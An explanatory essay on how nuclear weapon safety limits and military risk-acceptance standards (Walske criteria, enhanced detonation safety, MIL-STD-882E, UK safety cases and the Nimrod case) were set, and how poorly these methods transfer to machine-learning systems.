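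That criticism seems to rest on an oversight. The Army had set its peacetime limits at a tenth of the disaster rate, so the implied toll is 5 million, which is high but conceivable for a bomb of more than ten megatons on a large city. The comparison with natural disasters has worse problems, some of which the Project's analysts saw. People see a flood as tragic but unavoidable, but would blame the military and its scientists for a nuclear explosion. Officials might also mistake the explosion for an enemy attack and retaliate. Hellman does not endorse the comparison either, but he applied it to nuclear war in a post for the Federation of American Scientists. By the Army's standard, the chance of a full-scale war should be no more than about 0.0005% a year. His own preliminary analysis put the actual risk at least 100 times higher, and possibly 1,000 times.

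A bomb designer cannot use a limit for the whole country, so the Project's analysts converted it into a chance per weapon:

chance per weapon = explosions allowed per year × years in the stockpile ÷ number of weapons

They assumed that a weapon stays in the stockpile for ten years. The numbers of weapons are still secret, but with an invented figure of 5,000 weapons of 1–10 megatons, the formula gives 0.00005 × 10 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10 million. This happens to equal the goal that the analysts recommended for each weapon, over its whole life and from all causes.

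They also allowed an exception if the goal made a weapon "militarily unusable". The limit for a weapon ready for use, such as a bomb loaded on an aircraft, could then rise to one in 50,000, or to one in 10,000 for yields below 10 kilotons. The analysts calculated that the looser limit left a 22% chance that a weapon of 1–10 kilotons would explode by accident within ten years.

The analysts' most useful warning was that the military's requirements for new weapons usually covered only random component failures and left out human error. For example, the risk from one proposed warhead had to stay below one in 200,000 during storage, "exclusive of human error and fire". The analysts thought such figures gave an unrealistic picture of safety, because people cause far more accidents than faulty parts do. They assumed that component failures would cause a tenth as many accidents as human error, and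 set the limit for components at a tenth of the total limit. They admitted that the ratio came from limited knowledge and "educated guesses". If the ratio was right, making the components perfect would have removed less than a tenth of the risk.

### The Walske criteria

By the late 1960s, officials were using "one in a million" to mean different things. Some meant the chance of an explosion once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. Weaver adds that it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

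Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes how the government settled the matter. Stevens worked on weapon safety at Sandia for three decades and is a partisan of its engineers, but is candid about their mistakes. Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Defense Department dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then built the weapons. Walske saw that a limit of one in a million per weapon looked much worse when multiplied by a stockpile of, say, 10,000 weapons:

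10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

No official could defend a 1% chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers replied that they had always meant one in a million per accident. Walske kept that figure for accidents and made the limit for everyday conditions a thousand times stricter, at one in a billion, which brought the total down to one in 100,000. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore came from working backwards from a total that officials thought they could defend, and nobody had shown that engineers could meet it.

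Walske issued the criteria on 14 March 1968, and US weapons still have to meet essentially the same limits:

- In normal environments, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million per weapon for each accident or exposure.
- If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off from a single point, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million. This is one-point safety.

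A normal environment is one that planners expect the weapon to encounter and that should leave it in full working order. In an abnormal environment, such as a crash or a fire, the weapon must stay safe but need not work afterwards. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) defines a nuclear detonation as a nuclear yield of more than four pounds of TNT. The first two limits apply only until the weapon receives the signal that begins its deliberate use. For a missile warhead in flight, Walske allowed a one-in-10,000 chance of detonation before the final arming signal.

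One-point safety matters because a nuclear weapon works only if its conventional explosive goes off in a precisely coordinated way. A bullet or a fire would probably set off the explosive at one place, and the lopsided blast should scatter the nuclear material without a nuclear yield. An accident might also set off the explosive at several places. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports that designers had to evaluate this possibility but that the government had not yet written a requirement for it.

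The criteria cover only malfunctions of the weapon's own components. In *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan points out that the one-in-a-million figure assumes the accident has already happened. An air force that crashed twice as many bombers would therefore double the danger without breaching the limit. Rowan also found that the weapons laboratories include human error during manufacture and testing in their estimates, but perhaps not errors by the crews who handle deployed weapons. The criteria do not cover a launch by someone without authority, or one that a president orders because of a false warning. The Defense Department analyses unauthorised and accidental launches separately, but Rowan found no public description of the standards it applies to the results.

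The first two limits also do not cover the kind of accident that had embarrassed the government most. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. The explosive in its bombs also detonated, and the clean-up took four months. Neither accident produced a nuclear yield, so a weapon involved in a similar accident today could still meet the criteria.

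Wolfgang presents the criteria as a response to these two accidents. Stevens dates the discussions to 1967, before Thule, and says the ambiguous wording prompted them. Stevens's account is more convincing because the criteria resolve the ambiguity but don't address scattered plutonium.

### A loose nut and a room of burned boards

Officials had been reassuring the public for years. After one accident, a military spokesman called the chances of a nuclear explosion "so remote that they can be ruled out completely", but people inside the programme had reasons to doubt this.

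The 1961 crash at Goldsboro, in which a single switch prevented an explosion, was one of them. As the bomber broke up, one bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb came down much as it would have in an attack. Some safety devices worked by sensing the conditions of a bomb's fall, so they could not distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one. The switch that prevented the explosion was a simple low-voltage one that the crew normally set to "safe". Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, later noted that crews had several times flown with this switch already in the wrong position, because of a short circuit or somebody's mistake. According to Stevens, Sandia had designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better, but the Air Force had not yet installed the available kit. After the crash, the military took every bomb of that type off deployment until it had been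 modified.

A less famous incident in 1962 was in some ways more alarming, because it involved no crash. Ground crew unloaded four bombs from an aircraft that had been standing on alert overseas and found the safety switches of all four set to armed. Paul Souder, an engineer at Sandia, took seven months to find the cause, a loose nut in a junction box that had connected a disused heating circuit to the arming line. This was a clear common-cause failure, since one nut had defeated a safeguard on four weapons at once. The Defense Department did not count the incident as an accident, because it did not fit the official definition.

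In 1968 Sandia set up a small department under Stevens to find a better basis for safety. Donnell explains that earlier designers had assumed, without testing, that in a fire soldered joints would separate and break the circuit, and that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. A group under Stan Spray, together with Sandia's materials specialists, heated the components and found that the plastic insulating the circuits charred and that the char conducted electricity. Every plastic they tested for encasing circuit boards did this within some range of temperature and time.

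A fire can create new connections in a circuit, so the original diagram may no longer show how the circuit will behave. The group displayed its charred boards, wires and switches to managers and visiting officials in a "burned board room". One of the boards belonged to a new weapon, the W72. Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall the few finished units, then added fuses to the design.

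The tests also damaged the credibility of the fault trees that military contractors had been submitting. Stevens's staff had seen contractors claim that the chance of a failure was below one in ten billion, a number nobody had data to support. The contractors had multiplied failure rates for the circuit as drawn, but a fire would change the circuit. This is the kind of model error discussed in the previous section, and more careful multiplication could not have corrected it.

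### Designing for accidents nobody has thought of

The group gave up trying to predict how a weapon would behave in every possible fire and looked for a design with a few simple behaviours that engineers could predict and then check. The result was Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which has been the basis of US weapon safety since the 1970s.

Its first principle is isolation. Designers put the parts essential to a nuclear detonation inside a barrier that keeps out electricity and other forms of energy that could set them off. The barrier should then stop stray current, such as from a crashed aircraft, whatever its cause.

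A perfectly isolated weapon would never work, so the barrier needs a switch that can let power through. The second principle, incompatibility, is that this switch should respond only to a signal that an accident will not produce. Older switches let power through when they received 28 volts, the ordinary supply on an aircraft, so any loose wire might trigger them. The new switch, called a "strong link", responds only to a long, specific pattern called the "unique signal". The weapon does not store this pattern, so it has to come from outside when the crew deliberately arms the weapon. If the strong link receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently.

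No barrier can survive every fire, so designers need the third principle, inoperability. They make an essential part a "weak link" that fails permanently at less heat than it takes to break down the barrier or the strong link. By the time stray energy can get in, the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear detonation. Engineers call this the thermal race, and the weak link must always fail first. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel padlock in the same fire. The ice cream will melt long before the padlock softens, if it softens at all.

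The weak link relies on physical properties such as a melting point, which are the same whether a fire starts in a fuel tank or a truck, so engineers do not need a complete list of possible accidents. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and burned with five weapons aboard, exposing them to intense cold and then intense heat. No designer had planned for that combination, and a weak link would have made such planning unnecessary.

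The parts are also passive, meaning they do not have to detect an accident or act on it. For example, a material with a low melting point melts when it gets hot enough, without relying on a device that could fail, such as a fire alarm.

### Multiplying one in a thousand

The last principle, independence, supplies the numbers. Engineers can't show by testing that a single switch fails less than once in a million times. Wolfgang estimates that they would need tens or hundreds of thousands of switches, far more than the weapons programme would ever build. The rule of three from the previous section gives an even worse answer, three million tests without a failure. For a limit of one in a thousand, 3,000 tests would do. Designers therefore use two safety subsystems, claim one in a thousand for each, and multiply:

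0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Two subsystems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, give a combined chance of one in a million, which is the limit for accidents. In normal environments a third subsystem with the same chance of failing also counts, which lowers the combined chance to one in a billion.

The multiplication is correct only if the subsystems fail independently. Suppose that 1% of each subsystem's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, such as a bad batch of metal or a blow that crushes both. The chance that both fail is then

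(0.01 × 0.001) + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00001 + 0.00000098 ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 91,000. This is eleven times worse than the limit, although each subsystem is exactly as reliable as before and 99% of its failures are still independent. To bring the shared part down to a tenth of the limit, designers would have to ensure that no more than one failure in 10,000 had a common cause.

Adding a third subsystem does not help if the shared cause defeats it too. If 1% of failures disable all three, the chance of losing all three is still about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the limit for normal environments, which is one in a billion.

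The difference becomes large across a whole stockpile. If each of 10,000 weapons meets the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance that any of them detonates in normal conditions during its lifetime is about one in 100,000, as Walske wanted. With the 1% shared cause, it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or nearly one in ten. For accidents, suppose that the country has another 32 crashes and fires with two weapons in each. That makes 64 exposures. The chance of at least one nuclear detonation is about one in 16,000 if every weapon meets the limit, and about one in 1,400 with the shared cause.

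Testing the subsystems separately would not reveal a 1% shared cause, because each would pass. Ruling it out by testing the pair together would take about 300,000 trials without a joint failure. The case for independence therefore has to come from the design, for example from using two strong links that are made of different materials and work on different principles. Rowan adds that safeguards can interact in unforeseen ways, so that the extra protection itself causes a failure. Weaver, who is confident in the method overall, concedes that independence gets harder to achieve as a weapon becomes more complex.

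### Always and never

Every safeguard that can stop an accidental explosion can also stop a deliberate one. The military wants a weapon that always explodes on command and never explodes otherwise. Engineers call the conflict between these aims the "always/never" problem. When Sandia proposed adding sensing switches to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable.

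Reliability is easier to measure than safety, which helps to explain why safety so often lost when the two conflicted. One bomb requirement of the 1950s allowed the arming and fuzing system to produce a dud once in 200 times, a figure that about 600 successful trials would support. If a new safety switch stuck once in 1,000 times, it would use up a fifth of that allowance, and an officer who objected to the switch could cite the test results. An engineer who wanted the switch could only argue that it made a very rare event even rarer.

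Even when a weapon had the new safety equipment, its users might bypass it. Stevens gives the example of the B61-5, a bomb that had the enhanced safety features. The Air Force kept it on alert in Europe aboard ageing F-4 fighters, which could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens recommended that the ground crew send the signal before take-off, but the Air Force chose to use a bypass switch on the bomb's case. Its bombs then stood on alert without one of their two main protections against an accidental nuclear detonation. A calculation based on the bomb's design would still have given one in a million.

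Adoption was slow. Almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed some alteration, and according to Weaver both the Defense Department and the laboratories balked at the cost of changing them all. They mostly waited until each type was due for replacement or modernisation. In 1990, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers began work on the idea, only about half the stockpile had Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

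One of the weapons without up-to-date protection was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Sandia had worried about its warhead for about 15 years. In early 1988 Robert Peurifoy, a vice president at Sandia, invited the senior officials in charge of nuclear weapons to a briefing on the safety of older weapons but received no reply. Progress began in 1989, when Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the issue with the energy secretary. The Defense Department commissioned a study and insisted that it estimate the probability of an accident. The Energy Department had long maintained that the old hardware was too unpredictable in a fire for anyone to calculate that probability.

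The *Washington Post* reported the dispute in May 1990. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers while the study continued, and Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the safety of the whole stockpile. The study arrived in July, and its numbers supported the qualitative case Sandia's engineers had been making. In December, Cheney made the ban permanent, and the Drell panel issued its report. The panel wanted the government to promptly retire, improve or replace the remaining unsafe weapons, and it asked the defense and energy secretaries for a joint safety policy, which they signed in 1991.

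Stevens's account of this episode is openly one-sided, but the dates support its main point. Cheney acted before the probability estimate was ready. Officials could have acted years earlier on the engineers' explanation of how the warhead might fail.

### What the designers can show

Nobody has measured whether the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident is as low as one in a million, and nobody will be able to. Donnell says it is "impossible to test-in safety". Tests destroy the hardware, some of the necessary test facilities do not exist, and no number of tests could cover every accident. Engineers instead combine computer models with tests of parts and whole systems, closely control how critical parts are made, and keep sampling the stockpile to see how those parts age.

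A small number of tests can still support a strong claim, because engineers can measure a safety margin without waiting for accidents. Suppose that weak links fail at 250°C, give or take 10 degrees, and strong links hold until 600°C, give or take 20 (these figures are invented). Twenty tests of each would show a gap of about 350 degrees, many times larger than the variation between parts. The order would reverse only if a strong link failed far below its usual temperature and a weak link lasted far above its own, so these tests would be much better evidence of safety than twenty accidents without an explosion.

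The test evidence does not quite establish a one-in-a-million limit, because the engineers have to assume that the worst part in the stockpile resembles the twenty they tested and that a fire heats both links at about the same time. A jet of flame on the strong link alone could make it fail before the weak link, even if neither part was defective. Weaver's claim that a properly designed weapon meets the limits "regardless of the accident type encountered" goes further than this evidence supports. Weaver recalls that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s believed their weapons were safe until accidents and tests proved otherwise.

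The people who check the argument have some stake in the outcome. Rowan notes that the laboratories and departments that build, maintain and deploy the weapons also assess them every year, although outside panels review some of the work. Donnell describes reviewers whose job is to attack the designers' case, and admits that some part of every design falls short of the perfection that "assured safety" implies.

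The evidence shows that a weapon with strong and weak links is far safer in a crash than the Goldsboro bomb was, because a stray 28 volts no longer opens the switch and a fire disables the weapon before breaching the barrier. The designers cannot show whether the remaining chance of an accidental nuclear detonation is one in a million or one in 100,000. The limit has been useful mainly because they could not meet it by improving a single switch, so they had to look for a different kind of design.

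### What a learning system lacks

Software that learns from data lacks most of the conditions this approach depends on. The weak link relies on a known physical property, such as a melting point, and a trained model has no equivalent. The model's developers cannot name a condition under which it is certain to stop working before it does harm. They can test its behaviour, but they have no law of physics from which to predict that it will behave the same way in circumstances they have not tested.

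Incompatibility is just as hard to reproduce. A strong link ignores everything except one improbable pattern, but a language model is useful because it responds to ordinary text, which may contain instructions from an enemy as well as from its operator. Isolation conflicts with the purpose of an AI agent, which needs access to data and tools to do its job, whereas a bomb can deter for 30 years from behind its barrier. Using one model to check another may add little independent protection if the two learned from similar data, and two copies of the same model share every flaw.

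Engineers can still apply the principles to the equipment around the model. A physical switch that cuts the power, or a weapon release that needs a separate signal from a person, can be simple, passive and testable, as Donnell requires. Such a device limits what the system can do, but it does not make the system's decisions more predictable. It also gives no protection if the operators bypass it, as the Air Force did with the B61-5.

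## How do defence ministries rate the risk of weapons run by software?

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a common method for the US armed forces to rate the risks of tanks, missiles, drones and the software inside them. Before a programme exposes anyone to a risk, an official must sign off on it, and the rating determines how senior that official must be. Nuclear warheads have their own safety limits and specialists.

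### From hazard to signature

The method has eight steps, starting with a plan for the safety work. Engineers then list the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that causes unintentional death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. For example, it is a mishap if a missile kills the crew of a friendly jet, but not if it kills the enemy crew it was aimed at.

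For each hazard, engineers first decide how severe the mishap would be. A hazard goes in a severity category if it meets any one of that category's criteria, some of which cover environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
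| Marginal (3) | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

They then choose a probability level. The Department defines the levels in words and suggests numbers for them in an appendix. Severity and probability together give the risk level:

| Probability | Chance of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
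|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E) | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that engineers have removed altogether.

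Suppose a tank's turret could crush a crew member, and engineers expect this to happen in one tank in 500 over its life (an invented figure). A death is rated Catastrophic and a likelihood of one in 500 is rated Occasional, so the risk is High. The engineers must then try to reduce it, starting with the most effective kind of measure. Ideally, they redesign the turret so that nobody can reach the moving parts. If that isn't feasible, they try smaller design changes, then devices such as a switch that stops the turret when a hatch is open, then warning lights, and finally signs, training and protective equipment. If the hatch switch cuts the likelihood to one in 5,000, its rating becomes Remote and the risk becomes Serious. To reach Medium, they would have to cut the likelihood by another factor of 200.

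Once the engineers have verified that the measures work, an official must accept the remaining risk. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), its instruction on engineering, assigns the decision as follows:

| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The acquisition executive, the top procurement official of the armed service | Yes |
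| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | No |

The users' representative speaks for the units that will operate the weapon. According to a presentation in the conference archive of NDIA, a US defence industry association, acceptance of a risk is valid only for a specific configuration and operating environment. If a weapon in service turns out to be more dangerous than it was rated, the higher risk requires a new acceptance by an official.

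### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can test a few hundred valves to estimate how often one will stick, but software doesn't wear out as valves do. A mistake in the code is in every copy from the first day and does harm whenever the weapon meets the conditions that trigger it. The Department considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, and does not think historical data can supply it.

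It asks instead how much the software can do before a person or another device can stop it. Engineers put each software function in one of five control categories and combine the category with the severity of the possible mishap. This gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
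| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safeguards have time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another device must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
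| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how rigorous the checking must be. For index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

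This is a sensible way to allocate effort, because nobody has to guess the probability of a bug to see that the firing software needs more scrutiny than the cabin heating. But the index doesn't measure risk, as the Department warns. The Department expects the extra work to raise confidence in the software and perhaps make a mishap less likely, but doesn't put a number on either effect.

The required tasks are also vague. According to another presentation in the NDIA archive, it was hard to get customers and developers to turn them into requirements, so the services' software safety authorities wrote an implementation guide in 2016. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) identifies a similar problem with measures to reduce risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard.

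### A gun that picks its own targets

A hypothetical gun protects an airbase from small drones. Its software finds, selects and fires at targets by itself, because a drone may arrive too fast for a person to react. This makes the gun an autonomous weapon system covered by Directive 3000.09.

The main hazard is that the software mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone. People would die, so the severity is Catastrophic. Nobody can intervene between the software's decision and the shot, so the control category and the criticality index are both 1. The programme must therefore do the full set of analyses and tests. If it skips any of them, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The programme manager can then either pay for the missing work or ask the acquisition executive to accept a High risk.

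Suppose the programme does the work, and the tests show that the software sometimes confuses helicopters with large drones at dusk. An optional appendix to the standard suggests rating such a defect by counting the independent safeguards that remain. If there are none, the risk is High. The engineers could lower it to Serious by adding a circuit that blocks the gun whenever an aircraft's transponder sends a friendly signal. If they also prevented the gun from firing into the corridor that friendly aircraft use, the risk would fall to Medium, and the programme manager could accept it without the users' agreement.

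Counting safeguards is simple, but the count doesn't reflect how well each one works or account for common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several safeguards. For example, an electrical fault aboard the helicopter could disable both its transponder and its navigation, causing it to stray from the corridor.

The programme might instead add an operator who has to approve each shot. If the gun also has several independent safeguards, the software moves to category 3 and the index to 2, and the programme no longer has to analyse the code. That is reasonable if the operator can check the target on a separate radar or camera. An operator who has two seconds and sees only the software's own label, "drone", adds almost no protection. A strict reviewer would refuse category 3 in the second case, because the Department's definition calls for redundant sources of safety information, but a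 programme short of time has a reason to claim it.

### One death or a million

The Catastrophic category starts at one death and has no upper limit. A weapon that might kill one mechanic and a weapon that might kill a million people in a city are in the same column. The Remote row is also very wide, since its top is a thousand times more likely than its bottom. These two hazards therefore get the same rating:

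- one death, with a chance of one in a million: 0.000001 expected deaths
- a million deaths, with a chance of nine in 10,000: 900 expected deaths

Both risks are rated Serious, and the same official may accept either. This does little harm in a tank programme, where the number of people near the tank limits the worst accident, but it is a major flaw when rating systems that could spread or escalate. The Department lets programmes use modified tables with formal approval, so a programme could seek approval to add categories above Catastrophic.

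The bottom row, "Improbable", has no lower limit either. It covers everything below one in a million, so the matrix can't distinguish a chance of one in two million from the one in a billion that nuclear designers must meet in normal conditions. Slides on the drafting of 882E, also from the NDIA archive, trace the one-in-a-million boundary to the munitions world, where it "seemed 'unapproachable'", and include a joke that a committee designed the scale, "like a camel".

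A hazard can also be placed in the bottom row, "Improbable", without any data. The Department tells programmes that have no suitable figures to rely on the verbal definitions, and "Improbable" is defined as so unlikely that one can assume it may never happen in the life of an item. An engineer who has run none of the three million trials required under the rule of three can still choose "Improbable" if it seems right. For a Catastrophic hazard, that judgement moves the decision from the program executive officer to the program manager, who is also responsible for keeping the weapon on time and within budget.

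The choice of unit can have a similar effect. The Department allows probabilities per flight hour, per missile firing or per lifetime, among others, but the boundaries between levels have no units. If a fault has a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying an aircraft in each flight hour, its hourly probability is Remote and the risk is Serious. Over a life of 8,000 hours, the chance is nearly 8%, which is Probable and makes the risk High. Programmes must document the numbers they use, so a careful reviewer can catch this.

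### What critics and defenders say

The risk analyst Tony Cox made the best-known case against such tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, and can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Where severe accidents tend to be rare and mild ones common, as they usually are with weapons, Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

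The Pentagon's matrix can wrongly rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In its Remote row, a $10 million accident with a chance of two in a million is rated Serious, though its expected loss is $20. A $9 million accident with a chance of nine in 10,000 is in the same row and is rated Medium, though its expected loss is $8,100, about 400 times more.

People also disagree about where a hazard belongs on a risk matrix. David Ball and John Watt, in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), asked people to rate the hazards of leisure activities and travel. Ratings for the same hazard varied enormously, and long reflection did not bring them much closer. Military engineers share more training and data than those raters did, so they may agree more often about familiar hardware. There is less reason to expect this for new software.

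Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematical criticisms but disagree about what the matrices are for. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, argues in *What's Right with Risk Matrices?* that they are a practical way to organise a discussion and communicate its result, and that critics judge them as if they were precise instruments. Cox wanted people to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements behind them, but didn't call for abolishing them.

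The argument for the matrix is strongest for the Pentagon's main use of it, deciding who must sign off on a hazard. An army can't bring every hazard to its most senior procurement official, and a crude rule for sending the worst ones upwards is better than no rule. The argument is weaker when a program manager uses the matrix's colours to decide which hazard to spend money on. The ranking errors matter in that case, and the manager would do better to compare the estimated probabilities and losses directly.

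### The British alternative

British defence programmes use risk matrices too, but besides meeting a threshold they must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The idea comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, over a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The court held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Parliament put "so far as is reasonably practicable" into the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

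Here is how the test might work, with invented figures. A fire suppression system would cut the chance of a fire killing a vehicle's crew of two from one in 10,000 per year to one in 100,000. Over 20 years, it would save

2 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) × 20 = 0.0036 lives per vehicle

If the ministry values preventing a death at £2 million, that is worth £7,200. "Grossly disproportionate" means the ministry must be willing to pay well above this. With a factor of ten, the ministry should fit the system if it costs less than £72,000 per vehicle.

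MIL-STD-882E has a similar rule that engineers should reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. An American program manager can cite a tight budget as a reason to stop reducing risk, whereas a British one has to show that the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. But ALARP still requires an estimate of the risk, and there may be no defensible number for software.

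The British set out this reasoning in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators already required safety cases for nuclear sites, and extended them to offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Under Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's standard for safety management, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A team may use fault trees, tests, service records or a risk matrix, but it has to explain why they show that the system is safe enough. This approach suits novel technology better than a fixed table does, but it also makes it easier for a bad argument to go unchallenged.

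### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, appeared in October 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct in a bay beside a fuel tank. The danger had built up since the 1960s, when the original design put part of the ducting close to fuel. A modification in 1979 added more ducting, and the RAF later fitted air-to-air refuelling equipment. The ministry could have found the problem between 2001 and 2005, when its Nimrod team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

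The safety case missed the danger, and Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE Systems handed over its part in 2004, more than 40% of the hazards were still "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company had not made this clear to its customer. The ministry's team then rated the fire risk from the duct as "tolerable", and QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly.

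The safety case also treated fuel leaks as "improbable", although the RAF's inquiry found dozens a year across the fleet. This was worse than guessing without data, because the data existed and the people choosing the category did not use them. Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Years of cuts and reorganisation had also shifted the ministry's attention from airworthiness to budgets.

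The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate air safety independently of the people who buy and fly the aircraft. It also made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and written mainly by the people who use the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger, but the ministry kept the old name.

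Renaming would have addressed a real problem. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people told to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the method and carrying it out better. That seems right for the Nimrod, where a competent inspection of the bay could have found the duct, but even a conscientious team may not know where to look for faults in a trained AI model.

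### British rules for military AI

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, its main internal directive on AI. It covers the whole life of a system, from planning and data to testing, use and retirement, and turns the ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022 into duties for project teams. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee these duties. Existing safety rules also apply, so a weapon that contains AI still needs a safety case.

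JSP 936 has no equivalent of the American criticality index and sets no maximum failure rate. The team has to decide what evidence would justify its claims about the model. Engineers at the University of York have published one method for doing this, AMLAS (2021), in which a team uses the safety requirements of the whole system to derive requirements for the model, its training data and its tests. For the airbase gun, a team would have to show that the training images included enough friendly helicopters, at dusk as well as at noon, though how many are enough is still a matter of judgement.

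### Adapting the American method to machine learning

The US standard has no guidance on AI. In January 2021 the Air Force drafted a revision, 882F, to add some. Christopher Green, a Navy safety engineer speaking in a personal capacity, described the draft in a conference talk, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (2023). According to the draft's cover letter, existing guidance was "woefully lacking", and software safety analysis had always assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft included an unfinished AI criticality index.

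A trained model that no longer learns is often deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input, but engineers can't work out from its code what that output will be. The code for an image classifier may be a few hundred lines long, while its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. If the gun's target-selection software is such a model, analysing its code, as index 1 requires, will reveal little about whether it can recognise a helicopter.

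The month after the Air Force finished its draft, the Pentagon decided to set up a joint working group to consider whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace it with one from outside government. US law favours outside standards where practical. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the group identified 31 candidates, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, that candidate had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to accept a risk before exposing people to it.

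The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023 to address civilian harm. In the amendment, Change 1, it defined the term and told programmes to include any requirements for preventing such harm in their specifications. Hales lists no changes to the severity, probability or software tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would publish 882F in stages if the working group decided to keep the standard. In June 2026 the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, in *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed Change 1 as the current version.

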